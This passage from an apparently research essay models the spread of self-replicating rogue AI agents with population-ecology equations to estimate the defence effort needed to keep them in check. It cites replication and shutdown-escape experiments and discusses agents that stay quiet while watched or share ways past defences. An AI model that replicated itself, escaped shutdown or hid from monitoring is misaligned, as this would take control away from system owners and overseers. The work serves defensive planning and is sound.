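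Copies may also succeed less often than the original, and their success rate matters most because almost every member of a growing population is a copy. In the main series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first agent, 9% for its copies and 6% for copies of those copies. The targets differed between stages, so harder targets may explain part of the decline. In another test, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three successive machines in under three hours without human help.

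A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring if failure barely sets an agent back. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a test on an isolated network in which single attempts often failed, but copies kept returning to difficult targets until one succeeded. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts and makes 20 a day adds as many units on average as one that succeeds every time and makes one a day. The ratio s/T is therefore a better measure of growth than s.

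A copy also has to survive. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gave 21 model variants the job of keeping a service running while an automated process repeatedly shut parts of it down. Eighteen made copies of themselves in at least some runs, but only seven ever escaped by setting up a copy outside the group that the process was shutting down. Mistral Small 3.1 made copies in every run and never escaped. Counting the copies made would have badly overstated growth. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, though, and the most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, escaped in 70% of runs.

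*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It bases this rating on two studies from 2025, RepliBench and an experiment by Pan and colleagues, neither of which showed sustained replication against realistic obstacles. In later experiments by Air and colleagues, agents both broke in and copied a model in a single run, which fills one gap in the evidence. Those experiments did not show whether agents could keep doing so while somebody was trying to stop them.

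### Where the comparison with living populations is weakest

AI agents can plan, so s and u may depend on what the agents expect defenders to do. Fish can learn to avoid nets, but they can't agree to delay breeding until fishing stops. A population of agents might stay small and quiet while defenders were looking for it, then grow when they stopped. Defenders would measure a low r during the quiet period and set their effort too low.

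Planning can also work in the defenders' favour, since an agent may decline to replicate. GPT-5.4 refused the task in 56% of the runs by Air and colleagues. They also note that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although the measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The growth rate therefore depends on willingness as well as skill. Willingness is hard to treat as a constant, since Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs at the first stage of the copying experiment, in none at the second and in 78% at the third.

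Another difference is that many agents may run the same few base models. The equations treat losses as a steady share of the population, as if each agent faced a separate risk. But if a provider blocks one model, or defenders learn to recognise one pattern of behaviour, thousands of agents could disappear at once. Suppose the average loss is 20% per interval. If that average comes from a one-in-five chance of losing every agent, the population has an 11% chance of surviving ten intervals, however fast it grows in between.

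Because agents share models, a new model could raise s on the same day for every agent that switched to it. Fish breed faster when the water warms, but only within the limits of their biology, and any inherited improvement takes generations to spread. With sudden jumps in s, a smooth curve for r would be a poor guide, and defenders would need spare capacity before each release.

The most important difference, which Rob T. Lee raised in the botnet dispute, is that agents run on computers that belong to somebody. The owner can charge for computing power and notice when agents use more of it, which has no equivalent for fish in a lake. As a result, u may rise with the size of the population, which could raise a cooperation breakpoint or remove it. UK AISI found that the models it tested struggled with the identity checks that some services require. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable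 money* (2026) describes a program that reproduces on real commercial servers, but it has to rent each one and pay in Bitcoin. Such a population can grow only as fast as its income allows, even if every attempt to reproduce succeeds.

Ownership gives less protection when the owners are not paying attention. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models may be months away from copying themselves between cheap household devices such as television boxes. In their tests, one small model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. At a doubling time of three days, r is about 0.23 a day. Defenders would then have to remove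 each copy within about four days on average, and few people check their television boxes that often.

This is a forecast, and the study's models with 30 billion parameters or fewer still made mistakes when they had to combine all the steps. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that critics also object that the experiments were simplified and ran the controlling model somewhere other than on the devices. A swarm controlled from elsewhere still depends on a computer whose owner can switch it off.

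## Calculating how fast defenders' effort must grow

When the growth rate in the lake rose by two percentage points a year, the town needed another crew every five years. The interval stayed the same because the growth rate rose by the same amount each year. If the growth rate instead rises by a constant percentage of its current value each year, the town has to hire more crews each time to get the same delay.

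### The rule for steady growth

Let r grow at a continuous rate g and catchability, q, change at a continuous rate h, so that after t years r has been multiplied by e^(gt) and q by e^(ht). Let E units of effort remove a share qE^b of the population per unit of time. (The letters g, h and b had other meanings in the models of infection, handling time and cooperation.) In the simplest model b is 1, so doubling the effort doubles the removal rate. If b is below 1, effort has diminishing returns, perhaps because analysts investigate the same alerts or have already dealt with the easiest targets.

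The removal rate, m, then grows at h plus b times the growth rate of effort. To keep m/r constant, this sum has to equal g, which gives the rule:

required growth rate of effort = (g − h)/b

If effort stays fixed, m changes only at the rate h, and m/r falls until it reaches 1. With today's values of m and r, a fixed effort therefore lasts for:

holding time = ln(m/r)/(g − h)

Suppose r doubles every year and q does not change. A removal rate of twice the initial r is enough for one year, and a rate of four times the initial r is enough for two. Ten years would take a rate more than a thousand times the initial r. The exponent b does not affect how long a given removal rate is enough, but it does affect how much effort that rate takes. If b is 0.5, defenders have to quadruple their effort to double the removal rate, so they have to quadruple it every year to keep up with r.

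The table keeps r doubling every year and varies catchability.

| Change in q per year | Yearly effort multiplier, b = 1 | Yearly effort multiplier, b = 0.5 | A twofold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 4 | 16 | 6 months |
| Falls 20% | 2.5 | 6.3 | 9 months |
| None | 2 | 4 | 12 months |
| Rises 3% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 12.5 months |
| Rises 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 29 months |
| Doubles | 1 | 1 | Indefinitely |

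A margin that lasts only a year may still eliminate a population if r is high enough. With a twofold margin and r doubling every year, a fish population with r starting at 0.5 a year would lose only about a quarter of its members before it began to recover. But a population of 10,000 agents with r starting above about 4.5% a day would fall below one agent within the year, because the same twofold margin means a much higher removal rate when r is high. The population would stay at zero only if no new agents arrived.

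Defenders also have to plan for the time it takes to add effort. If a team needs six months to hire and train an analyst, and the growth rate r doubles every year, the team has to hire for a growth rate 41% above today's.

### If growth is linear or levels off

The required effort depends heavily on the assumption that r grows exponentially. The next table gives r as a multiple of its starting value in three invented cases.

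| Years | Doubles every year | Rises by the same amount every year | Levels off at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 4.8 |

A fivefold margin lasts 2.3 years in the first case. In the second, where r rises by the same amount each year, it lasts four years. The yearly increase in effort then falls from 100% in the first year to 10% in the tenth, which an ordinary budget might cover. In the third case, where r levels off, the margin lasts indefinitely, and a fixed level of effort is enough.

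All three cases are identical after one year, so a defender with only one year of data cannot tell which one applies. For AI agents, the ceiling on the chance of success does not guarantee the third case.

### A larger carrying capacity

Growth in K is much easier to handle as long as removal stays proportional. Holding a population at a chosen number N requires a removal rate of r(1 − N/K), which approaches r as K grows but never exceeds it.

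In the lake with 40% growth, three crews could hold the fish at 25,000. If the lake could feed 200,000 fish instead of 100,000, the town would need three and a half crews to hold them at 25,000. It would never need more than four, however large the lake became. A team that already holds a population at 1% of K would need only about 1% more effort to keep it at the same size, even if K became unlimited.

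This limit disappears when defenders work at full capacity, because the quota they then need rises in proportion to K. An overloaded security team therefore has to plan for growth in both r and the amount of hardware that agents could hijack.

### Layers of defence

Defenders can also block new members instead of removing existing ones, and the required effort may then grow far more slowly. Suppose patched software, separate credentials and sealed-off environments for agents' tools each independently stop half of the attempts to spread that reach them. With n such layers, the reproduction number falls from R0 to R0/2^n, so each time R0 doubles, defenders need only one more layer to keep the reproduction number at the same level.

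| R0 | Removal rate needed, as a multiple of the natural loss rate | Independent layers needed | Layers needed if 5% of attempts pass all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 6 |
| 32 | 31 | 5 | Impossible |

These amounts bring the reproduction number down to 1 or below. Removal has to rise roughly in proportion to R0, while the number of independent layers needed rises by one at each step. If every layer takes the same effort, total effort grows linearly while R0 grows exponentially.

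The last column shows the effect of a weakness that all the layers share. Each layer still stops half of all attempts on average, but 5% of attempts get past every layer, for example by exploiting a flaw in software that all the layers use. Adding layers then can't reduce spread by more than a factor of 20, and a seventh or eighth layer helps very little.

Defenders who all buy the same AI tools are likely to share weaknesses. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) warn in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that if an industry runs its monitoring agents on one underlying model, they will all have the same blind spot. They make a similar point about dividing a network into isolated segments to confine an outbreak. If the segments share credentials, an attacker can start an outbreak in all of them at once, and the division gives almost no protection.

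Agents can also make layers fail together by sharing what they learn. Once one agent finds a reliable way past a layer and tells the others, that layer no longer stops any of them. If R0 doubled every four months, defenders would need three new independent layers a year, plus replacements for any that agents had learned to bypass. It would be hard to keep inventing that many different kinds of defence.

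### Creep and resistance

Fisheries scientists have long dealt with rising catchability, which they call technological creep. Fishing boats get better engines, sonar and satellite navigation, so they catch a larger share of the fish per day at sea than they used to. Estimates of this increase for commercial fleets are typically 2 to 4% a year. At 3%, catchability doubles in about 23 years, but measuring effort in boat-days misses the change.

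Creep undermines a fishery manager's limit on boat-days, but it helps a pest controller, whose crews become more effective without costing more. It helps little against fast growth, however. If r doubles every year, creep of 3% a year makes a twofold margin last only about two weeks longer.

Removal itself can also lower catchability, because the animals that survive it leave the most descendants. Rats resistant to the poison warfarin appeared in Scotland in 1958, within about a decade of its introduction. AI agents could test several versions of an attack against a detection tool and use the one it misses, without waiting for generations of survivors. If r doubles every year while q halves, a twofold margin lasts only six months, and effort has to quadruple every year even without diminishing returns.

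Detection may also push attackers towards routes that defenders can't watch. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who divides a fixed amount of work between a watched route and one that defenders can't watch. As defenders spend more on detection, the attacker shifts work to the unwatched route and does more damage there. The attacker's total return still falls in this model, but a team that measures q only on the route it watches will overestimate how much of the whole population it removes.

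### How fast capability is growing

Defenders need a value for g to apply the rule to AI agents, but nobody has measured one. The nearest substitute is the growth of the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon of two hours means a model should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

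*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling time as 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161). For cyber tasks, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* revised the estimate from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports estimates by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals.

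| Kind of task | Estimate from | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR | 2019–2025 | 6.4 months | 3.6-fold |
| Software | METR | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| Cyber | UK AISI, November 2025 | Up to that date | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Cyber | UK AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Cyber | Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
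| Cyber | Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

The eight-month figure for cyber tasks is therefore out of date, and even 4.7 months may be too long. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either of UK AISI's trends predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. UK AISI could not tell whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump.

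More recent measurements do not suggest a slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Defenders should err on the side of assuming fast growth, so four months is a reasonable planning figure for late 2026.

The doubling time is more certain than the time horizons themselves, and the rule uses only the rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. One possible bias remains untested.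 If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

A steady exponential also describes only past growth. METR finds that it fits the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line, and sees no sign of the slowdown expected in a levelling-off curve. But a levelling-off curve looks exponential in its early part, so a good fit so far is weak evidence about when growth might slow.

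Limits on computing power could plausibly slow the growth in time horizons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of this growth and more computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about nine months. That would help defenders considerably, but their effort would still have to grow.

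### From capability to the growth rate

A model that completes tasks twice as long may not spread twice as fast. Suppose r is proportional to the time horizon raised to the power a. If the horizon doubles every D months, r doubles every D/a months. A twofold margin also lasts D/a months if q is constant.

| a | Yearly rise in r, horizon doubling every 4 months | A twofold margin lasts | Yearly rise in r, horizon doubling every 8 months | A twofold margin lasts |
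|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.23-fold | 40 months | 1.11-fold | 80 months |
| 0.5 | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| 1 | 8-fold | 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8 months |

Nobody has measured a, because that would require values of r for populations running on successive models, and none exist. The difference between 40 months and four months in the table comes entirely from uncertainty about a, so better estimates of the doubling time would not narrow the range much.

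In the replication tests by Air and colleagues, the chance of success, which is one part of r, rose about 14-fold in the nine months between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown about 4.8-fold over that period, which suggests an exponent of about 1.7. But Opus 4 succeeded only twice, so the 14-fold ratio is uncertain. The exponent also can't stay that high, because Opus 4.6 already succeeded 81% of the time, and that rate can rise by only about a quarter on the same targets.

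On harder targets, the same sequence could start again from a low success rate. The value of *a* would then depend on which targets agents attack and how well their owners defend them. UK AISI's tests cannot determine that value, because they use undefended systems. In its simulated attacks on small company networks, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. UK AISI does not know how such results would carry over to defended networks, and plans to add active defences to its tests.

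The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises fairly steadily with completion time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if *r* depended smoothly on difficulty, *a* would vary along the scale.

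### What defenders actually spend

The research company Gartner forecast in July 2025 that worldwide spending on information security would grow by 12.5% in 2026, to $240 billion. ISC2, a professional body for security workers, estimated that the global security workforce grew by only 0.1% in 2024, to about 5.5 million.

If effort grows by 12.5% a year, q is constant and returns do not diminish, defenders can keep pace with a population that doubles every four months only when a is below about 0.06, or below about 0.11 if it doubles every eight months. If a is 0.5 and the doubling time is four months, q would also have to rise about 2.5-fold a year for defenders to keep pace. Where a shortage of trained staff limits effort, effort is practically fixed, and the formula for holding time is more relevant.

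However, total security spending is a poor measure of the effort against rogue agents, because nearly all of it goes on other threats and a small programme can grow quickly for a while. If a thousandth of the $240 billion went on removing agents, that part could grow 2.8-fold a year for between six and seven years, or eightfold a year for a little over three, before it equalled all of today's security spending. Defenders might therefore keep up for several years by moving money from elsewhere, if they could also find enough people.

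### An arms race with a fixed defence budget

The rule treats g as outside the defenders' control. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, attack and defence affect each other, and a constant defensive effort can win permanently. They distinguish detection, which defenders have to keep matched to the attackers' capability, from prevention, which accumulates. If each unit of prevention cuts the danger by the same proportion, steady additions can offset exponential growth in capability because the cuts multiply, as they do with layers.

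Their model has two equations. A is the attackers' capability and P is the stock of preventive measures:

dA/dt = A(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξA

Attackers' capability would grow at the rate μ without prevention, and it decays at the rate δ. Prevention slows its growth because attackers gain less from skills they have fewer chances to use, and θ sets the strength of this effect. Defenders add to the stock of prevention at a constant rate π, while each unit of capability reduces that stock by opening new weak points at a rate ξ.

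The two sides balance when capability A is π/ξ and prevention P is ln(μ/δ)/θ, or 0.60 and 1.61 with the paper's illustrative numbers. This balance is unstable, so a small departure usually grows. If capability starts low and prevention high, prevention accumulates and capability dies away. In the opposite case, capability reduces prevention to zero and keeps growing. The same yearly effort can therefore succeed or fail depending on how early it starts, much as the same crews could eliminate a small fish population but not one that had already grown beyond their control.

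The assumption that prevention slows the growth of capability is weak for rogue agents, because companies improve their models to sell them and would not stop if hijackable servers became scarce. If prevention does not slow that growth, a constant π always fails eventually. With the paper's numbers, capability that started at 0.1 would pass 0.6 after about 4.5 units of time, and new weak points would then open faster than defenders could close them.

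The comparison of costs is more robust. In the paper's example, future costs count for 10% less each year, and keeping detection matched to the attackers' capability costs 5 units in total if capability does not grow. The total reaches the budget of 8 units when capability grows by 3.75% a year and becomes infinite at 10%. Removing a dangerous power, for example by revoking a credential or deleting a destructive tool, costs 2 units however fast capability grows. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the two measures are not substitutes, because in their model detection limits reversible harm and removing powers prevents irreversible harm.

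An infinite total means that the yearly cost grows faster than the discount rate, but defenders might still be able to afford it for several years. If more capable attackers keep opening new weak points, the cost of gradual prevention also rises with capability, and its long-run advantage over detection shrinks to a constant factor. Defenders therefore gain most from changes that also limit new weak points, such as giving agents fewer permissions.

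All the parameters are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee describe the growth rate of attackers' capability as the most important unknown, and they leave out improvement in defenders' capability, which could matter as much.

### When both sides use AI

The models that make agents better at breaking in can also help defenders find flaws, sort alerts and shut agents down. UK AISI says defenders have already reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. If q rises as the time horizon to the power d, the required growth in effort depends on the difference between a and d. When the time horizon doubles every four months and a is 0.5, effort has to grow 2.8-fold a year if defenders gain nothing from better models, but only 1.23-fold if d is 0.4. If d is at least 0.5, a fixed effort remains sufficient indefinitely.

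Defenders can benefit from new models without adopting each one immediately. If d is 0.5 and they are always six months behind, they need about 68% more effort than if they were up to date, but this percentage does not grow. The same reasoning applies to agents that run on open-weight models, which lag behind the best closed ones. Air and colleagues found that open-weight models were improving at replication in step with the leading models, so this lag would give defenders a constant advantage.

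Two things could make the defenders' lag longer. Attackers can use unreliable tools because a failed attempt usually does them little harm, while a defender's tool that wrongly shuts down a hospital server does real harm. Defenders also have to protect everything they own, so the cost of running AI models is a bigger burden for them than for an attacker, who needs only one opening. But a software maker can use AI to find a flaw before release and remove it for every customer, which no attacker can undo. Defenders might therefore gain the advantage eventually, though they could face a dangerous period first.

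Plans should also be based on the slowest defenders rather than the average one. Banks may buy new tools within months, while small utilities, clinics and volunteer-run software projects often struggle to install ordinary updates. For these slower defenders, d may be close to zero. If they have enough machines to support a population of agents, that population can begin to grow when their margin runs out, even if every bank has kept up. With a twofold margin, a four-month doubling time and a = 0.5, that would happen after eight months.

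## Seeing early that a fixed effort no longer holds

If those utilities were suppressing a population of agents when their margin ran out after eight months, the population would be at its smallest at that moment and would take about six and a half more months to regain its original size. Someone who watched only the number of agents would not see it rise above its starting level for over a year.

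The delay is easier to follow in a slower, invented example. A population of 10,000 has a net growth rate (growth minus removal) of −0.2 a year, which rises by 0.04 each year because r rises while the removal effort stays the same.

| Year | Net growth per year | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 10,000 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 7,300 |
| 5 | 0 | 6,100 |
| 8 | +0.12 | 7,300 |
| 10 | +0.20 | 10,000 |
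| 15 | +0.40 | 44,800 |

The effort stops holding the population down in year 5, but the population does not regain its starting level of 10,000 until year 10. By year 15 it is more than four times that level. When net growth rises by the same amount each year, the recovery takes as long as the decline did, so the failure also stays hidden for longer when the initial margin is larger. If net growth had started at −0.4, the population would have begun to grow in year 10 and returned to 10,000 in year 20.

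The growth rate gives a much earlier warning. Between the first four yearly counts, it is −0.18, then −0.14, then −0.10 a year. A straight line through these values reaches zero in year 5, so an analyst with perfect counts could forecast the failure two years ahead.

A survey that always finds 60% of the population still gives the right growth rate, but random errors can hide a change in it. If each count is typically 10% off, the growth rate calculated from two counts is typically off by about 14 percentage points, while the true rate changes by only 4 points a year. The analyst then needs more frequent or more precise counts, or separate measurements of additions and removals.

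### A growing type inside a shrinking total

Even an accurate growth rate for the whole population can mislead if types within it grow at different rates. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 units belong to an old type that shrinks by 20% a month, and the other 100 belong to a new type that grows by 30% a month.

| Month | Old type | New type | Total | Change in total over the last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
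| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | – |
| 3 | 5,069 | 220 | 5,289 | −19% |
| 6 | 2,595 | 483 | 3,078 | −15% |
| 9 | 1,329 | 1,060 | 2,389 | −4% |
| 12 | 680 | 2,330 | 3,010 | +14% |
| 18 | 178 | 11,246 | 11,424 | +29% |

The total falls for nine months. After three months it is still shrinking almost as fast as if the new type did not exist, although the new type has more than doubled.

A random sample of 300 units has a 95% chance of including at least one of the new type at the start, and a sample of the same size three months later would contain about 12. A team that classified 300 units a month could therefore see the takeover about six months before the total began to rise.

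However, the new type's share can rise even while its numbers fall. This would happen if the new type shrank by 5% a month and the old type by 20%. To find each type's growth rate, the team has to multiply that type's share by the total population at each count and see how the result changes over time.

Denmark saw in early 2021 that its COVID-19 restrictions were not holding down the Alpha variant (B.1.1.7). *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7* (Michaelsen, Bennedbæk and colleagues, 2022) examined the five weeks from 4 January, when restrictions did not change. Alpha grew at a rate of 0.021 a day while the other lineages shrank at 0.062 a day. At those rates, Alpha cases double in five weeks and the others fall by almost 90%. If Alpha starts at 2% of cases, total cases keep falling for about two months, until Alpha makes up three quarters of them.

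Danish researchers could forecast Alpha's spread early because laboratories were already sequencing many positive tests, and Britain had warned other countries about it. On 2 January, when Alpha made up less than 2% of cases, they forecast that it would pass 50% in mid-February. The growth rates above give nearly the same date, since a gap of 0.083 a day takes a variant from 2% to 50% in 47 days. The forecast became a key argument for extending the lockdown and for tracing the contacts of Alpha cases more intensively.

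This took a lot of data. During those five weeks, laboratories obtained good genomes from more than three quarters of positive tests. Even so, 37% of the Alpha cases that Michaelsen and colleagues analysed came from a single introduction in November, before anyone in Denmark was monitoring the variant.

### Why removal counts mislead

Most teams know how many targets they removed last month, but this number alone is weak evidence of whether the population is under control. In the simplest model it equals qEN, so it can double because the team has twice as many analysts (E), because its tools find targets twice as easily (q), or because there are twice as many targets (N). Dividing by effort corrects for the first cause but not the other two.

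The collapse of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador illustrates the problem. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* compares catches from research surveys, which sample the stock independently of the fishing fleet.

| Catch per survey tow | Share of tows, 1981 | Share of tows, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kg | 76% | 97% |
| 100 to 500 kg | 22% | 2% |
| Over 500 kg | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |

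Cod had become scarce across most of the area, but the densest patches remained about as common as before until 1992, after which they disappeared too. Crews look for dense patches, so they could keep making good catches while the stock declined, which means that q rose as N fell.

Catch per unit of effort can fall more slowly than the fish stock, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. If it is proportional to N^0.3, for example, where N is the size of the stock, a 90% fall in the stock only halves the catch per unit of effort. Clark and Mangel found in a model of surface tuna that catch per unit of effort may have no significant correlation with the size of the stock. Boats catch only the tuna that gather in schools at the surface, and if those schools have a maximum size, fish from below can replace the ones the boats take.

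A pest controller risks the opposite error, underestimating growth, because with the same exponent a tenfold increase in the population only doubles the number removed per hour of work. Security analysts who search mainly at a few hosting companies where they often find rogue agents might likewise report steady results while the agents multiply elsewhere.

### What to measure instead

Lamprey managers in the Great Lakes estimate a population's size by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many turn up in later catches. If they mark 200 lampreys and later catch 500, of which 20 are marked, the stream holds about 5,000. The estimate is unreliable when few marked animals are recaptured. With only two marked animals among the 500, it would be 50,000, but with three it would be about 33,000 and with one it would be 100,000. According to Outdoor News (2026), too few marked lampreys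 turned up in two of Lake Erie's five index streams, so scientists had to estimate those populations with a model.

Two independent searches allow the same calculation without releasing marked rogue agents. Suppose a provider's billing checks find 200 agents, a network scan finds 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The billing checks found 30 of the scan's 150, or 20%. If they also found about 20% of all agents, the population is about 1,000. If both searches miss the same well-hidden agents, the true number is higher. Defenders can also estimate q directly by planting harmless test agents and measuring what share the team finds, as long as the test agents are as hard to find as real ones.

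Time to detection is another useful measure, but averaging the ages of the agents removed each day gives a biased estimate when the population is growing. Suppose defenders remove 20% of agents a day, so an agent lasts five days on average. While the population is steady, the agents removed each day are also five days old on average. If additions then rise to 30% a day, this average falls to about 3.3 days, because a growing population contains a larger share of young agents. Detection then appears faster, even though defenders still remove 20% a day and the population is now growing.

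The remedy is to follow all the agents that started in the same week and record what share is still running after, say, ten days. The count has to include agents the team discovers much later, so each week's figure keeps changing for some time.

### Warning signals near the threshold

Some ecologists look for signs of an approaching threshold that do not require knowing r or m. When removal exceeds growth, a small surge in numbers fades at a rate of m − r. If that gap narrows from 0.2 to 0.05 a year, a surge takes four times as long to fade, which ecologists call critical slowing down. Each count then resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation). The counts also vary more because random disturbances accumulate.

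When removal keeps ending small outbreaks, their size is a more direct signal. If Rc is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one case reaches an average total of 1/(1 − Rc) cases, which is 2 when Rc is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. If successive clusters of agents got larger, a defender would have reason to worry even if every cluster still died out.

Drake and Griffen (2010) tested for critical slowing down in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*. They gradually worsened conditions for some replicate populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and kept conditions constant for others. Four statistical indicators gave evidence of the approaching threshold as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the deteriorating populations crossed it. The populations in constant conditions did not show these patterns. The signals were less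 reliable without this comparison, because the populations were still settling down when the deterioration began.

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on yeast populations with a breakpoint. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls and share the resulting sugar, so they grow about 40% faster at medium densities than at low ones. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of every culture, such as 1 part in 750, to fresh medium and discarded the rest. The discarded share acted as a removal rate.

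At a dilution of 250, every culture survived. Between 500 and 1,600, dense cultures survived and sparse ones died out, and at higher dilutions all cultures collapsed. Dai and colleagues then followed at least 46 cultures at each dilution for five days. Variation relative to the average began to rise at a dilution of about 1,000 and eventually more than quadrupled. The autocorrelation time, which measures how long a deviation persists, rose from less than two days to more than a week. Skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, did not change systematically, although other researchers had proposed it as a signal.

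The experiment also tested resilience directly. A day of salt shock killed off the cultures at higher dilutions, while those at lower dilutions recovered.

Both experiments are good evidence that the signals exist, but the warning in the yeast came late. Expressed as a continuous removal rate, a dilution of 1,000 is only about 6% below one of 1,600. The yeast experiment also used dozens of copies of each population, whereas a defender has only one internet to watch. And both experiments drove populations towards extinction, while a defender needs to know when a suppressed population is about to escape.

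The second wave of COVID-19 in Europe tested the signals in that direction, and they mostly failed. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* found that most indicators fell sharply instead of rising reliably. Its simulations suggest that the signals work poorly if the epidemic has had too little time to settle after the first wave and conditions then change quickly. The same would probably apply to AI agents, since a new model can change their growth rate within days.

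False alarms are common too. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012), a variance-based test tuned to catch 90% of approaching transitions also raised an alarm in 49% of simulated cases where no transition was coming. If a threshold were approaching in one year out of ten, about five in six of the test's alarms would be false. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always produce the warning signals without having a critical transition.

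Studying only populations that collapsed can also make the signals look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) simulated populations that were not approaching any threshold and picked out those that collapsed by chance. These populations often had the same rising variance and autocorrelation. Defenders would do better to spend their money on measuring growth by type, and to treat these signals as a reason to look more closely.

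### Sea lampreys and the pandemic

Sea lampreys, which feed on the blood of other fish, spread from the Atlantic into the Great Lakes. In the mid-1900s they numbered nearly 2.5 million there and killed about 100 million pounds of fish a year, according to the Great Lakes Fishery Commission's *Noxious Sea Lampreys Took Advantage of COVID-19 Pandemic, New Study Finds* (2025). Since the 1950s, crews have held the population at about a tenth of its peak, mainly by treating streams with a pesticide that kills the larvae. This is suppression in the strict sense, because the treatments cannot eliminate the lampreys.

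Travel restrictions during the pandemic interrupted the work. A commission official told Ontario Out of Doors that crews completed only about 33% of normal treatments in 2020 and 75% in 2021. The lamprey population in Lake Superior rose from about 25,000 to 65,000, and in Lake Ontario from about 5,000 to a peak of 60,000, according to MeatEater's *Study Finds that COVID Gave Lamprey an Upper Hand in Great Lakes*.

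Smithsonian Magazine's *Bloodsucking sea lampreys made a comeback in the Great Lakes during Covid* explains that the increase became visible only in 2022 because the lampreys' life cycle delays the effect of treatment by about two years. Anyone who compared treatments and lamprey numbers in the same year could have concluded that the treatments had stopped working.

How clearly the increase showed also depended on what was measured. *Sea Lamprey control reduction during the COVID-19 pandemic corresponds to rapid increase* (Marcy-Quay, Lewandoski and colleagues, 2025) reports that adult lampreys increased across the lakes, but that wounds on lake trout were only weakly related to the reduction in treatment. In Lake Ontario, however, a measure combining wounds on several species rose clearly. The commission reports that wounds on Chinook and coho salmon there increased more than tenfold.

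Sea lamprey numbers fell slowly after normal treatment resumed. In 2024, crews still captured about 23% more adults than the pre-pandemic average, based on figures in SooToday's *Sea lamprey populations jump in all five Great Lakes*. The table gives the latest population levels, from Sarnia News Today's *Sea Lamprey population down in Great Lakes except Lake Erie* (2026).

| Lake | Target | 2025 | 2026 |
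|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 10,421 | 40,610 | 29,767 |
| Huron | 31,274 | 44,591 | 29,602 |
| Michigan | 20,526 | 21,273 | 20,211 |
| Ontario | 14,065 | 11,584 | 7,281 |
| Erie | 3,263 | 803 | 923 |

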